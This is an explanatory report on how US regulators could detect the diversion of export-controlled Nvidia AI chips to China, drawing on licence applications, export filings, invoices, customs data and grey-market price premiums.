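# Detecting the diversion of export-controlled AI chips through price, sales and customer records

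## How AI chips are controlled, sold and diverted

AI chips are processors that perform the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. The United States treats them as goods with both military and civilian uses, and requires exporters to get a licence before sending the more powerful chips to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and decides on licence applications.

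Diversion is the transfer of a controlled chip to a buyer, place or use that export rules do not allow. It can begin with a sale that looks ordinary, in which a company outside China orders servers, pays for them and takes delivery. The servers then go to somebody else. Nobody reports this second transfer, so a regulator has to infer it from market prices, invoices, shipment and inventory records, and the customer details in licence applications.

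### The controls since 2022

BIS imposed the first broad controls on 7 October 2022 and announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It added certain high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the Commerce Control List, its register of goods that can need an export licence. It also required licences for items bound for supercomputers in China. It gave mostly military reasons (weapons development, faster planning and logistics, autonomous systems) but also cited human rights abuses.

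A year later, on 17 October 2023, BIS announced tighter rules in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Two changes dealt directly with diversion. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, BIS extended the licence requirement to 40 more countries where it saw a heightened risk that chips would be sent on to China. It also extended the requirement to companies headquartered in the targeted countries, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid it by buying through a foreign subsidiary or branch.

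Nvidia meanwhile kept designing chips for China that fell within the limits, including the H20, whose legal status changed twice in a few months. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and that the Trump administration reversed course that summer. Nvidia's own filing, quoted by Capital Brief, stated that the government granted some H20 licences in August 2025 but that Nvidia had not yet shipped anything under them. Officials also expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue. An H20 sold to a Chinese customer in March 2025 needed no licence, but the same sale in May did. Checking whether a sale was lawful therefore requires its date as well as the chip model and destination.

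In January 2026 BIS began allowing exports of the H200, which is considerably more powerful than the H20, to China in limited cases. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that the first shipments made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July. In November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion.

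### Headquarters count as well as location

The 2023 package's headquarters requirement, which covers foreign subsidiaries, caused confusion for about a year. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, which moved the requirement for the most powerful chips to another part of the regulations. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new scheme, and exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed along with the rule that now contained it.

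BIS answered on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the requirement had applied since November 2023 and still did. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5" in the regulations), and to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the company itself operates. On 17 June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement covers servers and other products containing the chips as well as bare chips. Its one allowance was that, until further notice, bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise comply with the rules need not stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of equipment because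 of the guidance.

China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of abusing export controls. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that trade lawyers saw the guidance more as a clarification than a new restriction. They are right about the text, but the practical stakes were still considerable because Chinese technology firms that could not get Nvidia's best chips at home had turned to data centres in Southeast Asia.

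Under the guidance, a seller needs to know who owns a customer as well as where the customer is located. A recipient in Singapore, the United Arab Emirates or Malaysia may have a parent company in Shenzhen. In *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised exporters to identify the parent and its headquarters before they ship. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, recommended tracing the ultimate beneficial owner, meaning the people or company that ultimately own or control the customer. The delivery address is already on the paperwork, but the seller has to research ownership, often using company registers in other countries.

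Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule, an application to export H200s from the United States to a customer in China can receive case-by-case review. But applications to send the same chips to that customer's subsidiary in Malaysia, or to re-export them to China from a third country, face a presumption of denial. The lawful route into China is therefore directly from the United States, and an H200 that reaches a Chinese data centre through a foreign reseller is very unlikely to have a licence.

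### From Nvidia to a data centre

A data-centre chip is of little use alone, so most customers buy a machine in which a server builder has mounted several chips, commonly eight, with memory, networking and cooling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three sales routes. Some end users buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE, and others buy through distributors, which are large wholesalers, and resellers. Distribution is concentrated in a handful of big companies, including Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex. These distributors rarely deal with end users and instead supply resellers, which are many smaller firms around the world.

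AI servers can pass through several firms before they reach the end user. For example, Nvidia sells 80 chips to a server builder, which sells ten servers containing them to a distributor. The distributor sells the servers to a reseller, which sells them to the end user. Each firm's accounts record the firm it sold to. Nvidia deals directly with the builder only, and the reseller is the only firm that deals directly with the end user.

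Nvidia or the builder can ask who the end user will be, and the paperwork for a controlled export generally has to name one. But when the sale goes through an intermediary, the answer comes second or third hand, from a firm that earns its margin only if the sale goes ahead. The original seller's information gets worse with each further intermediary. Even an end user who bought directly from Nvidia, with every document in order, can resell the machines a year later, and the earlier sellers may never learn of it unless somebody checks in person.

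The billing address on an invoice may not show where the chips went. Singapore accounts for a large amount of Nvidia's billing, but Nvidia stated in its 2025 filing, as Fortune reported, that the goods behind this revenue are "almost always shipped elsewhere". Customers based in the United States accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue billed to Singapore in the latest quarter, according to the filing. Multinational companies often centralise their invoicing in one office, so the billing country, the destination country and the country where the customer's parent has its headquarters may all differ. The licence requirement depends on the last two.

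### Diversion and the grey market

Chips leave this chain in several ways, which differ in where the deception occurs. Harithas, in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, divides the process into four stages: initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from a port, and transshipment (moving goods on through an intermediate country). Harithas argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers can combine tactics from different stages. But this argument is based on what smugglers could do, and the study describes the details of the trade as opaque.

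A front company is a firm that buys in its own name to hide the real buyer. Its registration, bank account and order may all be genuine, but it falsely claims that it will use the chips itself. In a third-country shipment, the goods first go to a country where the sale raises less suspicion or needs no licence, and are then shipped onward. The last step is often resale inside China, where a dealer sells the machines to whoever wants them. The same consignment can be bought by a front company in a third country and resold by a Chinese dealer. People in the legitimate trade are sometimes involved too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

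The trade in restricted chips inside China is called the grey market because Chinese law generally lets people buy and sell the chips, but whoever supplied them from abroad without a licence broke American law. A dealer in Shenzhen therefore risks less by quoting a price than the exporter did by arranging the shipment, so outsiders can sometimes learn what the chips cost there without learning how they arrived.

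Diversion includes not only smuggling chips into China but also delivering servers to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence, even if the machines never leave Malaysia and the shipping documents are accurate. However, BIS took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling remote access to computing power was not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company could therefore use a foreign data centre to rent time on chips that it could not have bought. The November 2026 rule restricted this by requiring a licence when a supplier knows that chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing to such companies.

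### Who is liable after a resale

Nvidia and the server builders are not automatically liable for what a reseller does with their products. Avellar and Grunewald explain that they become liable if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, a seller has knowledge of a fact if it is certain of the fact or aware of a high probability that it is true. Conscious disregard of known facts, or wilful avoidance of them, can be evidence of that awareness.

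In practice, the knowledge standard works through red flags, which are facts about a sale that oblige the exporter to ask further questions before shipping. If a new customer with no visible business in computing orders a large number of servers, the seller has to find out why. BIS forbids sellers from deliberately avoiding the answer, which it calls "self-blinding." Without this rule, sellers could more easily avoid liability by asking fewer questions, because it would be harder to prove what they knew. In May 2025 BIS published additional red flags and recommended checks specifically for AI chips, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted.

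The standard depends on what each seller knew or avoided knowing. A builder that asked sensible questions and got plausible answers has probably met its obligations, even if a reseller two sales later lied. Liability then falls on the reseller, which may be a small company in a country where BIS has no officers.

American law applies to that company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS cites as its authority, covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or use within one foreign country. The controls also cover some chips made outside the United States, if their manufacture depends on American technology. They could not work otherwise, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. The obligation stays with the product through every resale, which US agencies express as "the law follows the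 goods".

The obligation is hard to enforce. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign firm on its own, but a criminal case requires an indictment from the Department of Justice and then, usually, an arrest and extradition. To trace chips that a foreign company now owns, investigators may need to see that company's books and perhaps visit its premises. Avellar and Grunewald think this may be impractical without formal cooperation from the government concerned.

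### Three questions for the records

A regulator in this position has wide legal powers but limited information, and it can try to learn three things from records. The first is whether the price is normal. Someone buying to resell in a restricted market can afford to pay more than someone buying to use the machines, so an unusually high price may be a sign of diversion. It may also reflect a shortage or an ordinary price rise. For example, TNW reported in August 2026 that Nvidia had told customers to expect server prices to rise by more than 15% early the next year.

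The chips may also not be where the sales records place them. If a reseller invoiced a data centre for 80 chips and the data centre has only 16, the other 64 are unaccounted for. The customer may not be a real business either. A company can have a registration number and a director but no building, no power supply and no reason to own a server.

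## Which records exist and who can see them

A server's price, location and customer rarely appear together in one document. The price is on an invoice in the seller's accounts, the owner may be the only company that knows the location, and how much information BIS has about the customer depends on whether anyone had to apply for a licence. Of the six kinds of record that matter most, BIS routinely receives licence applications and export filings, and has to seek out the rest.

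| Record | What it normally contains | Who holds it, and from when | Can BIS get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence application | Applicant, purchaser, intermediaries, end user, intended use, model, quantity, unit price | BIS, before export | Yes, automatically |
| Electronic export filing | Exporter, foreign recipient, destination, product code, quantity, value, licence number or exemption code | The US government's Automated Export System, normally before departure | Yes, but only for goods leaving the United States |
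| Invoice and serial-number record | Buyer, billing and delivery addresses, date, model, price, serial numbers | The seller, from the sale or shipment | On demand from US companies; with difficulty from foreign ones |
| Distributor's sales report | Product, quantity, reseller, sometimes the resale price and the end customer's name | The distributor and manufacturer, often monthly | On demand from US companies; no routine supply |
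| Foreign customs declaration | Importer, exporter, product code, weight or quantity, declared value | The foreign customs service, from the border crossing | Usually only if that government cooperates |
| Online listing in China | Model, asking price, claimed stock, photographs | The marketplace, until the seller deletes it | Yes, like anyone else |

### What exporters send to the government

Exporters apply for licences through SNAP-R, BIS's online system. The standard form, BIS-748P, has separate boxes for the purchaser, any intermediate consignee (a firm that handles the goods on the way), the ultimate consignee who receives them abroad, and the end user, so an honest applicant describes much of the sales chain. The form also asks for the model number, quantity, intended use and unit price. The unit price is what the applicant charges its own customer, so if that customer is a reseller,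 the form doesn't show the resale price. The quantity and price are also forecasts, because a licence normally lasts four years and the exporter may ship less than it planned or charge a different price in that time.

The exporter or its shipping agent normally submits the export filing just before the goods leave. The filing includes a code for the type of recipient (direct consumer, government body, reseller or other). The reported value is the selling price plus the cost of getting the goods to the port of departure. Dividing it by the quantity gives the unit value, a rough substitute for a price. According to BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*, the agency already takes the data for its reports on conventional arms from export filings instead of asking exporters to report again.

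The big limitation of the Automated Export System is that only goods leaving the United States need a filing. A server assembled in Taiwan and flown to Malaysia never appears in it, although US law governs the chips inside. BIS has an application if the sale needed a licence, but otherwise it may have no record of the sale.

BIS also requires special reports on some goods, and a few are much more detailed than anything it routinely collects on AI chips. Exporters of high-performance computers to certain countries must report the end user's name and address, the carrier, the waybill number and the serial numbers by the end of the following month. The performance threshold for this duty uses a different measure from the AI chip controls, so it does not single out AI servers. Exporters of more than 100 thermal imaging cameras to certain friendly countries must give the serial number of every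 camera that has one. For AI chips, a duty added in January 2025 requires chip factories to report each quarter the models and quantities they make for certain "authorized" chip designers, along with a customer-vetting form. The factories can leave out designers that are also on BIS's approved list. None of these reports includes a price.

But BIS has asked for values before. *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) described a licence exception for chips slightly below the control limits. Companies using it for certain chips had to notify BIS of the parties to the sale and the shipment's volume and value, from which BIS could calculate a unit value.

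### Companies' own books

Invoices are the best evidence of what a buyer paid. Sellers usually keep serial numbers with them to track which machines are under warranty. If investigators find an H100 in Shenzhen, the model name shows only that somebody broke the rules. With the serial number, they can ask Nvidia which server builder bought the chip, ask the builder which server it went into and who bought that server, and so on down the chain. If the server passed through a distributor and a reseller, investigators need records from four companies, and they can't trace it past the first one that refuses or has kept no record.

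Distributors' sales reports can shorten the search. Manufacturers commonly require distributors to report what they sold and to whom, partly to calculate rebates. These reports cover sales the manufacturer took no part in, and may include the price. The big distributors are also convenient to ask because there are few of them, and several are American companies whose records BIS can demand. The end customer's name is less reliable than the rest of the report because it usually comes from the reseller, and a reseller diverting servers will supply a false one.

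### Foreign customs data and Chinese listings

When servers cross a border outside the United States, the local customs service may be the only government body with a record. Its declarations name the importer and exporter, but most governments publish only monthly totals by product and country. The international product codes used for those totals generally group AI servers with ordinary ones. An unusual rise in computer exports from Malaysia to China might justify a closer look, but the increase could be office equipment. BIS normally needs the other government's help to see individual declarations, although some countries let commercial data firms sell shipment records.

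Customs data also depend on what the shipper wrote on the form. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that most of the Chinese chip sellers interviewed by news organisations used overseas shell companies and simple tricks such as relabelling shipments as tea or toys. A search for computers in customs records will miss a server declared as tea. The weight and value might look odd for tea, but only to somebody with a reason to check that shipment.

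Online listings come from sellers in the destination country. CNAS searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 domestic listings for export-controlled chips, many with photographs. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same machines, and a broker may advertise machines it has not yet found. Listings rarely identify the exporter unless a photograph shows a legible serial number. Sellers can delete listings at any time, so investigators have to save them on the day they appear.

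### What an application for H200s must contain

BIS's rule of 15 January 2026 made licence applications for some chip exports to China and Macau more informative. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, the applicant must supply several things beyond the ordinary form. The rule covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is BIS's measure of computing speed. It multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data move between the chip and its memory. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second.

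Much of this information concerns American supply. The applicant must state how many of the chips have gone to commercial customers in the United States for use there, and certify that exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. The total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to US customers since its launch. If American customers have received 100,000 H200s, the limit for China and Macau is 50,000.

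The applicant must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users, and that no such user will get remote access. It must describe the physical security of the site, and obtain and pass on a description of the recipient's know-your-customer checks, which verify who the recipient's own customers are and what they will do with the chips. If the recipient will rent out computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote users that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.

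The list of remote users is probably the most useful of these for detecting diversion, because BIS can look up the names and later compare them with the customers the data centre actually serves. The description of customer checks is weaker evidence because it comes from the Chinese recipient, which has an interest in making its procedures sound strict. BIS has said it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. An applicant can also qualify by promising to submit the certification before export, so officials may have to decide before they have all the supporting evidence.

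Every shipment must also go through an independent testing laboratory in the United States that is headquartered there and has no financial stake in the sale. The laboratory can test a sample of its choice from each batch, and it certifies that the chips perform as the application describes. This would catch an exporter that tried to send a more powerful chip under an H200 licence, but it doesn't establish where the chips go afterwards. The whole shipment has to be available to the laboratory, but the rule does not require it to record serial numbers.

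The lack of serial-number reports matters more now that some H200s can be in China legally. An investigator who finds one in a Chinese data centre has to establish whether it came in a licensed shipment, and a serial number is much more useful for this than a model name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also warned that selling H200s to China creates ambiguity and makes enforcement harder. BIS could partly address this problem by making serial-number reports a condition of individual licences.

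The new requirements do not include a price. However, the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Unique Application and Submission Requirements* shows that they add to the ordinary application form, so the applicant must still give a unit price on that form. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, few enough for officials to read each one.

### Sales that needed no application before November 2026

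For years, most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil produced no licence application because the 2023 controls required licences for certain groups of countries, and these five were outside those groups. On 8 June 2026, eCFR's *Regional stability*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, still contained the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS never enforced. Under that text, an H100 server for Kuala Lumpur needed a licence.

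In practice, however, an exporter could, without applying for a licence, ship advanced chips to a locally owned company in any of the five countries, to a company there with an American, Japanese or European parent, or to a data centre there that planned to rent computing power to Chinese companies. The exporter did have to apply if it knew that the chips were going on to a prohibited user, or if the buyer fell under the headquarters requirement.

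Whether BIS received an application therefore depended on what the buyer told the seller about itself. A front company that passed for an ordinary Malaysian business also appeared not to need a licence. Sales that hid a Chinese customer were thus among the least likely to produce an application, and BIS could not have caught them by screening applications better.

Sales to some Chinese-owned buyers may not have produced licence applications either. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month enforcement gap may have let Chinese companies abroad buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, without licences, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. BIS reads the law as having required a licence for every such sale throughout that period. An investigator who finds a shipment from 2025 with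 no application needs to find out who owned the buyer at the time, because the missing application is evidence of a violation if the owner was Chinese but not if the owner was Malaysian.

For these older shipments, BIS has to rely on other records. Goods shipped from the United States have an export filing with a named recipient and a value. For goods shipped directly from a factory in Asia, the evidence is in company books and foreign customs files.

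### What the November 2026 rule adds

Since 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, and BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027.

The requirement also covers transfers within each country. A Malaysian company that wants to sell its used server cluster to another Malaysian company may now have to apply to BIS first. Before November, such a sale could lawfully take place without BIS receiving any record of it. However, a company that is knowingly diverting servers will not apply.

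Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the sale is reported. According to Morrison Foerster, whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report it. The exemption probably removes a lot of trade from licensing, because American cloud companies run large data centres in several of these countries. Whether the reports include a price depends on instructions that BIS publishes on its website and warns may change. A price field would add little for shipments from the United States, because their export filings already declare a value, but it would help much more with sales between two foreign companies, for which BIS otherwise receives no figure.

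The rule also obliges data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in China, Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. Indirect ownership is the hardest to trace. For example, a Singaporean company may belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a fund with Chinese investors, and each step may require a different register. The seller keeps the findings in its files, and BIS will see them if they form part of an application or if it asks for them. BIS can then compare what the seller found with what the seller should have found.

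The rule also requires a licence for data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies from those countries and have a combined TPP above 12 million, roughly 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster notes that operators must add together sites they have linked to work as one. Splitting a large Chinese customer's work between two linked buildings therefore does not avoid the requirement.

If a data centre starts to serve such customers above the threshold, even long after the original sale, its owner or operator also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the export. Operators that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. Systems that only recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt.

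The deadline could give BIS its first applications for many chips that have already reached Southeast Asia, but those applications may be incomplete. Morrison Foerster describes the rule's statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements as significant but contestable. An operator that fears BIS will treat its past business as illegal has a reason to disclose as little as it can.

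### Resale prices, later transfers and inventories

Even after both rules, BIS has no regular source for what resellers charge. Suppose a builder sells ten servers to a distributor for $3 million, the distributor sells them to a reseller for $3.15 million, and the reseller sells them to a front company for $4.5 million. If the builder was the exporter, the government's records contain the $3 million price, which is normal. The 43% jump that might have raised suspicion is in the reseller's accounts. To find it, BIS would need to already suspect the reseller or have a licence application from it.

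Later transfers are just as hard to follow in countries that require no licence. If a company in one of these countries sells its used servers to another local company, the two of them may have the only records. Some changes of control do not involve an invoice for the chips. If a Chinese company buys all the shares in a foreign data-centre operator, the servers stay in the same building and belong to the same legal entity, but that entity now has a Chinese parent. The only trace may be an entry in a company register that BIS has no particular reason to read.

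A third gap is that the general rules do not require a foreign owner to tell BIS each year which chips it still has, although a particular licence or authorisation can require this. BIS can add up the chips that exporters declared for a customer, but it cannot subtract those the customer has since sold, returned or scrapped.

The record-keeping rules only partly fill these gaps. US export regulations generally require companies to keep their records for five years after the export, or after any later re-export or diversion that they know about. A seller that exported chips in November 2022 and never learns of a diversion can therefore discard its invoices starting in November 2027. The rules apply to people and companies under US jurisdiction, and to those abroad that a specific provision requires to keep records. They may not cover a small foreign reseller whose sale needed no licence, and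 even if they do, BIS still has to persuade the reseller to hand over its records. The duty to keep invoices also does not require anyone to compile an inventory.

### The proposal to report every sale

In June 2025 CNAS proposed that BIS create a more complete record by using its existing powers to require a notification for every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. CNAS argued that this would make chips outside the United States much easier to track and enforcement more efficient. If each notification included serial numbers, BIS could look up the last declared owner of a chip that turned up in China, instead of searching the records of four companies.

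A notification rule could expose smugglers even though they will not report themselves. If a reseller reports receiving 64 chips, never reports selling them, and one of them appears in Shenzhen, the reseller has to explain how it got there. BIS would also have an easier case to prove, because it could penalise a seller for failing to report the transfer. At present it often has to show what the seller knew about its customer's plans. A smuggler could report a sale to a front company that then disappears, but that would be a false statement to the US government, and it would give investigators a name and a date.

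The notifications should take companies little time to fill in. In its January rule, BIS estimated that an export filing takes three minutes and a licence application just under thirty. Ten servers that pass from Nvidia through a builder, distributor and reseller to an end user are sold four times, so at three minutes each the notifications would take twelve minutes. These official estimates look optimistic, but even ten times that figure would be only two hours, spread over four companies, for servers worth millions of dollars. More of the work would fall to BIS, which CNAS itself describes as under-resourced. It would have to match the notifications, correct mistyped serial numbers and follow up chips that seem to be missing. If it didn't, the register would burden honest companies and do little to hinder dishonest ones.

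Confidentiality is a harder problem. A distributor may fear that Nvidia or a server builder would use its customer list, one of its main assets, to sell to those customers directly. Sending notifications straight to BIS rather than up the sales chain would address most of this concern. US law already restricts the disclosure of licensing information and export filings, and BIS could give notifications the same protection. BIS could do less about foreign objections. A government that has bought chips for its own data centre may not want to tell the US government where they are, and some countries' secrecy laws may prevent a local reseller from reporting its customers. A single database of who owns the world's advanced AI chips would also be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

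These problems are reasons to prefer a narrower scheme. It could cover complete servers and large consignments of separate chips, and record the serial numbers, the new owner and the country. Companies would give BIS the exact address on request. The scheme could leave out the price, which companies would probably be most reluctant to disclose, and BIS could demand the invoice when something else about a sale looked wrong. BIS would be unable to screen prices routinely, but companies would be more likely to comply.

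The November rule strengthens the case for such a scheme. It requires licences for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but smugglers can move their purchases to a sixth. The Secretary of Commerce can add that country to the list, but only after somebody notices that its imports have grown. If the servers come from Taiwan and the buyers claim to be locally owned, BIS currently receives no licence application or export filing to alert it.

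## What grey-market prices in China reveal

BIS can find out roughly what a smuggled server costs in China without an exporter's cooperation. Dealers there advertise on social media and talk to journalists, since Chinese law generally allows what they do. Investigators can use their prices to calculate the price premium, the percentage by which a product costs more in a restricted market than in an unrestricted one. If a server costs $300,000 in the United States and $450,000 in Shenzhen, the premium is 50%, and a smuggler has $150,000 to cover costs, risk and profit.

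Reported premiums on Nvidia's newest servers have ranged from about 15% to well over 100% since 2025. Some of that variation is real, and some comes from comparing different things.

### Making two prices comparable

The two prices have to be for the same machine, but the word "rack" can refer to different ones. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) gives prices for "racks" of eight B200s, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each is a single machine about the size of a large suitcase. In data centres, "rack" more often means a whole cabinet. Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 72 chips, and one Chinese distributor told the Financial Times that it had sold ten of those for close to 40 million yuan each. Confusing the two kinds of rack would produce an elevenfold price difference unrelated to smuggling. Comparing the prices of single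 cards and servers is also misleading, because a server's price includes memory, networking and cooling.

American prices usually leave out sales tax, while Chinese prices may include 13% value-added tax. If the $450,000 price for the server in Shenzhen includes this tax, the price before tax is about $398,000 and the premium is 33% instead of 50%. Neither the Financial Times nor Reuters says whether its Chinese prices include tax.

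Exchange rates can also change a server's dollar price when its yuan price has stayed the same. The Financial Times' conversions in July 2025 imply about 7.16 yuan to the dollar. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*, a Reuters report (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026), used 6.83 the following April. Between those dates, a server that stayed at 3.5 million yuan would have gone from $489,000 to $512,000. It is safer to record the yuan price and convert it at that day's rate than to rely on published dollar figures. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* converts the same 600,000 yuan to $82,000 in one paragraph and $67,000 in another, while the Reuters rate gives $88,000.

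Nvidia does not service or repair diverted servers, so the buyer in Shenzhen pays more for a less useful product. If support accounts for $20,000 of the $300,000 American price, the comparable American price is $280,000 and the premium rises to 61%. Some repairs are still available. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned chips. Nobody has published an estimate of what Chinese buyers think the missing warranty is worth.

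An asking price is only what a dealer hopes to get. Contracts and payments are better evidence, but they tend to come with fewer details about the product. Calcalist, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a trader in Shenzhen took an order for a dozen Blackwell servers in January 2025. The customer put about $3 million in escrow, to be held by a third party until delivery. That is about $250,000 a server, around half of what eight-chip B200 servers cost that summer. Without knowing which chips the servers contained, or how many, one can't tell whether prices later doubled or the customer had ordered smaller machines.

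The Financial Times' 2025 figures are among the better sourced, because its reporters reviewed dozens of sales contracts and spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals. The 2026 figures come mostly from interviews with traders. A trader with servers in stock gains if customers read that prices are soaring, so it is better to have several independent sources for each figure.

### Reported prices from 2023 to 2026

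In June 2023 Reuters reported that vendors in Shenzhen were asking up to $20,000 for an A100 card, around double the usual price. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, and in 2023 it was still one of the main chips for training AI models. Later reports are mostly about complete servers.

| Date | Product | Price in China | US price | Premium | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 card | Up to $20,000 | About $10,000 | Up to 100% | Reuters |
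| Mid-May 2025 | Server with eight B200s | Over 4m yuan | Not given | Not given | Financial Times |
| July 2025 | Server with eight B200s | 3m–3.5m yuan (up to $489,000) | Not given | About 50% | Financial Times |
| Late 2025 | Server with eight B300s | About 4m yuan | About $500,000 | About 15% | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | Server with eight B300s | About 7m yuan ($1.02m) | About $550,000 | About 86% | Pan and colleagues |
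| June 2026 | DGX B300 server (eight chips) | Over 8m yuan ($1.17m) | About $400,000 | Over 190% | Financial Times |
| June 2026 | A100 server | Up to 600,000 yuan ($88,000) | Not given | Not given | Financial Times |

In late 2025, a Chinese buyer could get a B300 server for only about 15% more than an American buyer. That is surprisingly little, given the export controls and that the B300 had begun shipping only that September. Smugglers must have been getting the new servers fairly easily. By the end of April 2026, the Chinese price had risen by 75% and the American price by 10%.

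Most of the increase in the premium, from 86% in April to over 190% in June, comes from using a lower American price. OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, summarising the Financial Times' June report, puts the typical US retail price of a B300 server at about $400,000. Reuters' sources had said $550,000 two months earlier. With Reuters' figure, the June premium is about 113%. The $150,000 difference between the two US figures is nearly as large as the gap between Chinese and American prices in July 2025.

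According to Tom's Hardware's account of the same June report, A100 servers rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 yuan ($88,000). This compares a typical price with a top price, so the usual increase was probably less than threefold. Even at the top price, A100s were probably no more expensive than in 2023. If a server holds eight of them, $88,000 is $11,000 a chip with the rest of the machine included, compared with up to $20,000 for a bare card in 2023. The chips had lost value as they aged, then regained some of it when buyers could not get anything newer.

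There is less evidence for autumn 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of a B300 "rack" at $2.8 million on 9 November. "Rack" could mean a 72-chip cabinet or an eight-chip server. The server is more likely, because $2.8 million for a cabinet would be half of what the Chinese distributor claimed to have charged for the older GB200 version in 2025, which is hard to believe after a year in which other Nvidia prices in China doubled. If so, the price had more than doubled since June and was about 400% above Reuters' April figure for the US. A regulator should want a second source before relying on this price.

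### The smuggler's break-even point

A premium can be turned into a statement about risk. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for U dollars each where they are freely available. Getting each one to a customer in China costs another t dollars for freight, middlemen, bribes and Chinese taxes. A server that arrives sells for C dollars, and one that the authorities seize on the way brings in nothing. If a share p of the servers is lost, the smuggler receives (1 − p) × C on average for each server bought, and has spent U + t. The trade pays as long as the first amount is larger than the second:

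(1 − p) × C > U + t

Rearranging gives the largest share of shipments the smuggler can lose without losing money:

p < 1 − (U + t) / C

In July 2025, C was up to $489,000, and a premium of 50% implies that U was about $326,000, a gap of $163,000. If t is zero, the break-even loss is 1 − 326,000/489,000, or one third. For example, three servers would cost $978,000, and if one were seized, the other two would sell for the same amount.

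When t is zero, the break-even loss depends only on the premium, m, and equals m/(1 + m). This gives 13% for the 15% premium of late 2025 and 46% for the 86% premium of April 2026.

Real smugglers would give up at seizure rates well below these limits. If moving each server costs $50,000, the July 2025 limit falls from 33% to 23%. Punishment also lowers the limit. If each seizure leads to fines, legal costs and lost business worth F dollars, the condition becomes p < (C − U − t) / (C + F). With F at $500,000 and t back at zero, the limit is about 16%. A prison sentence is hard to express in dollars, but for many people it would outweigh everything else in the formula.

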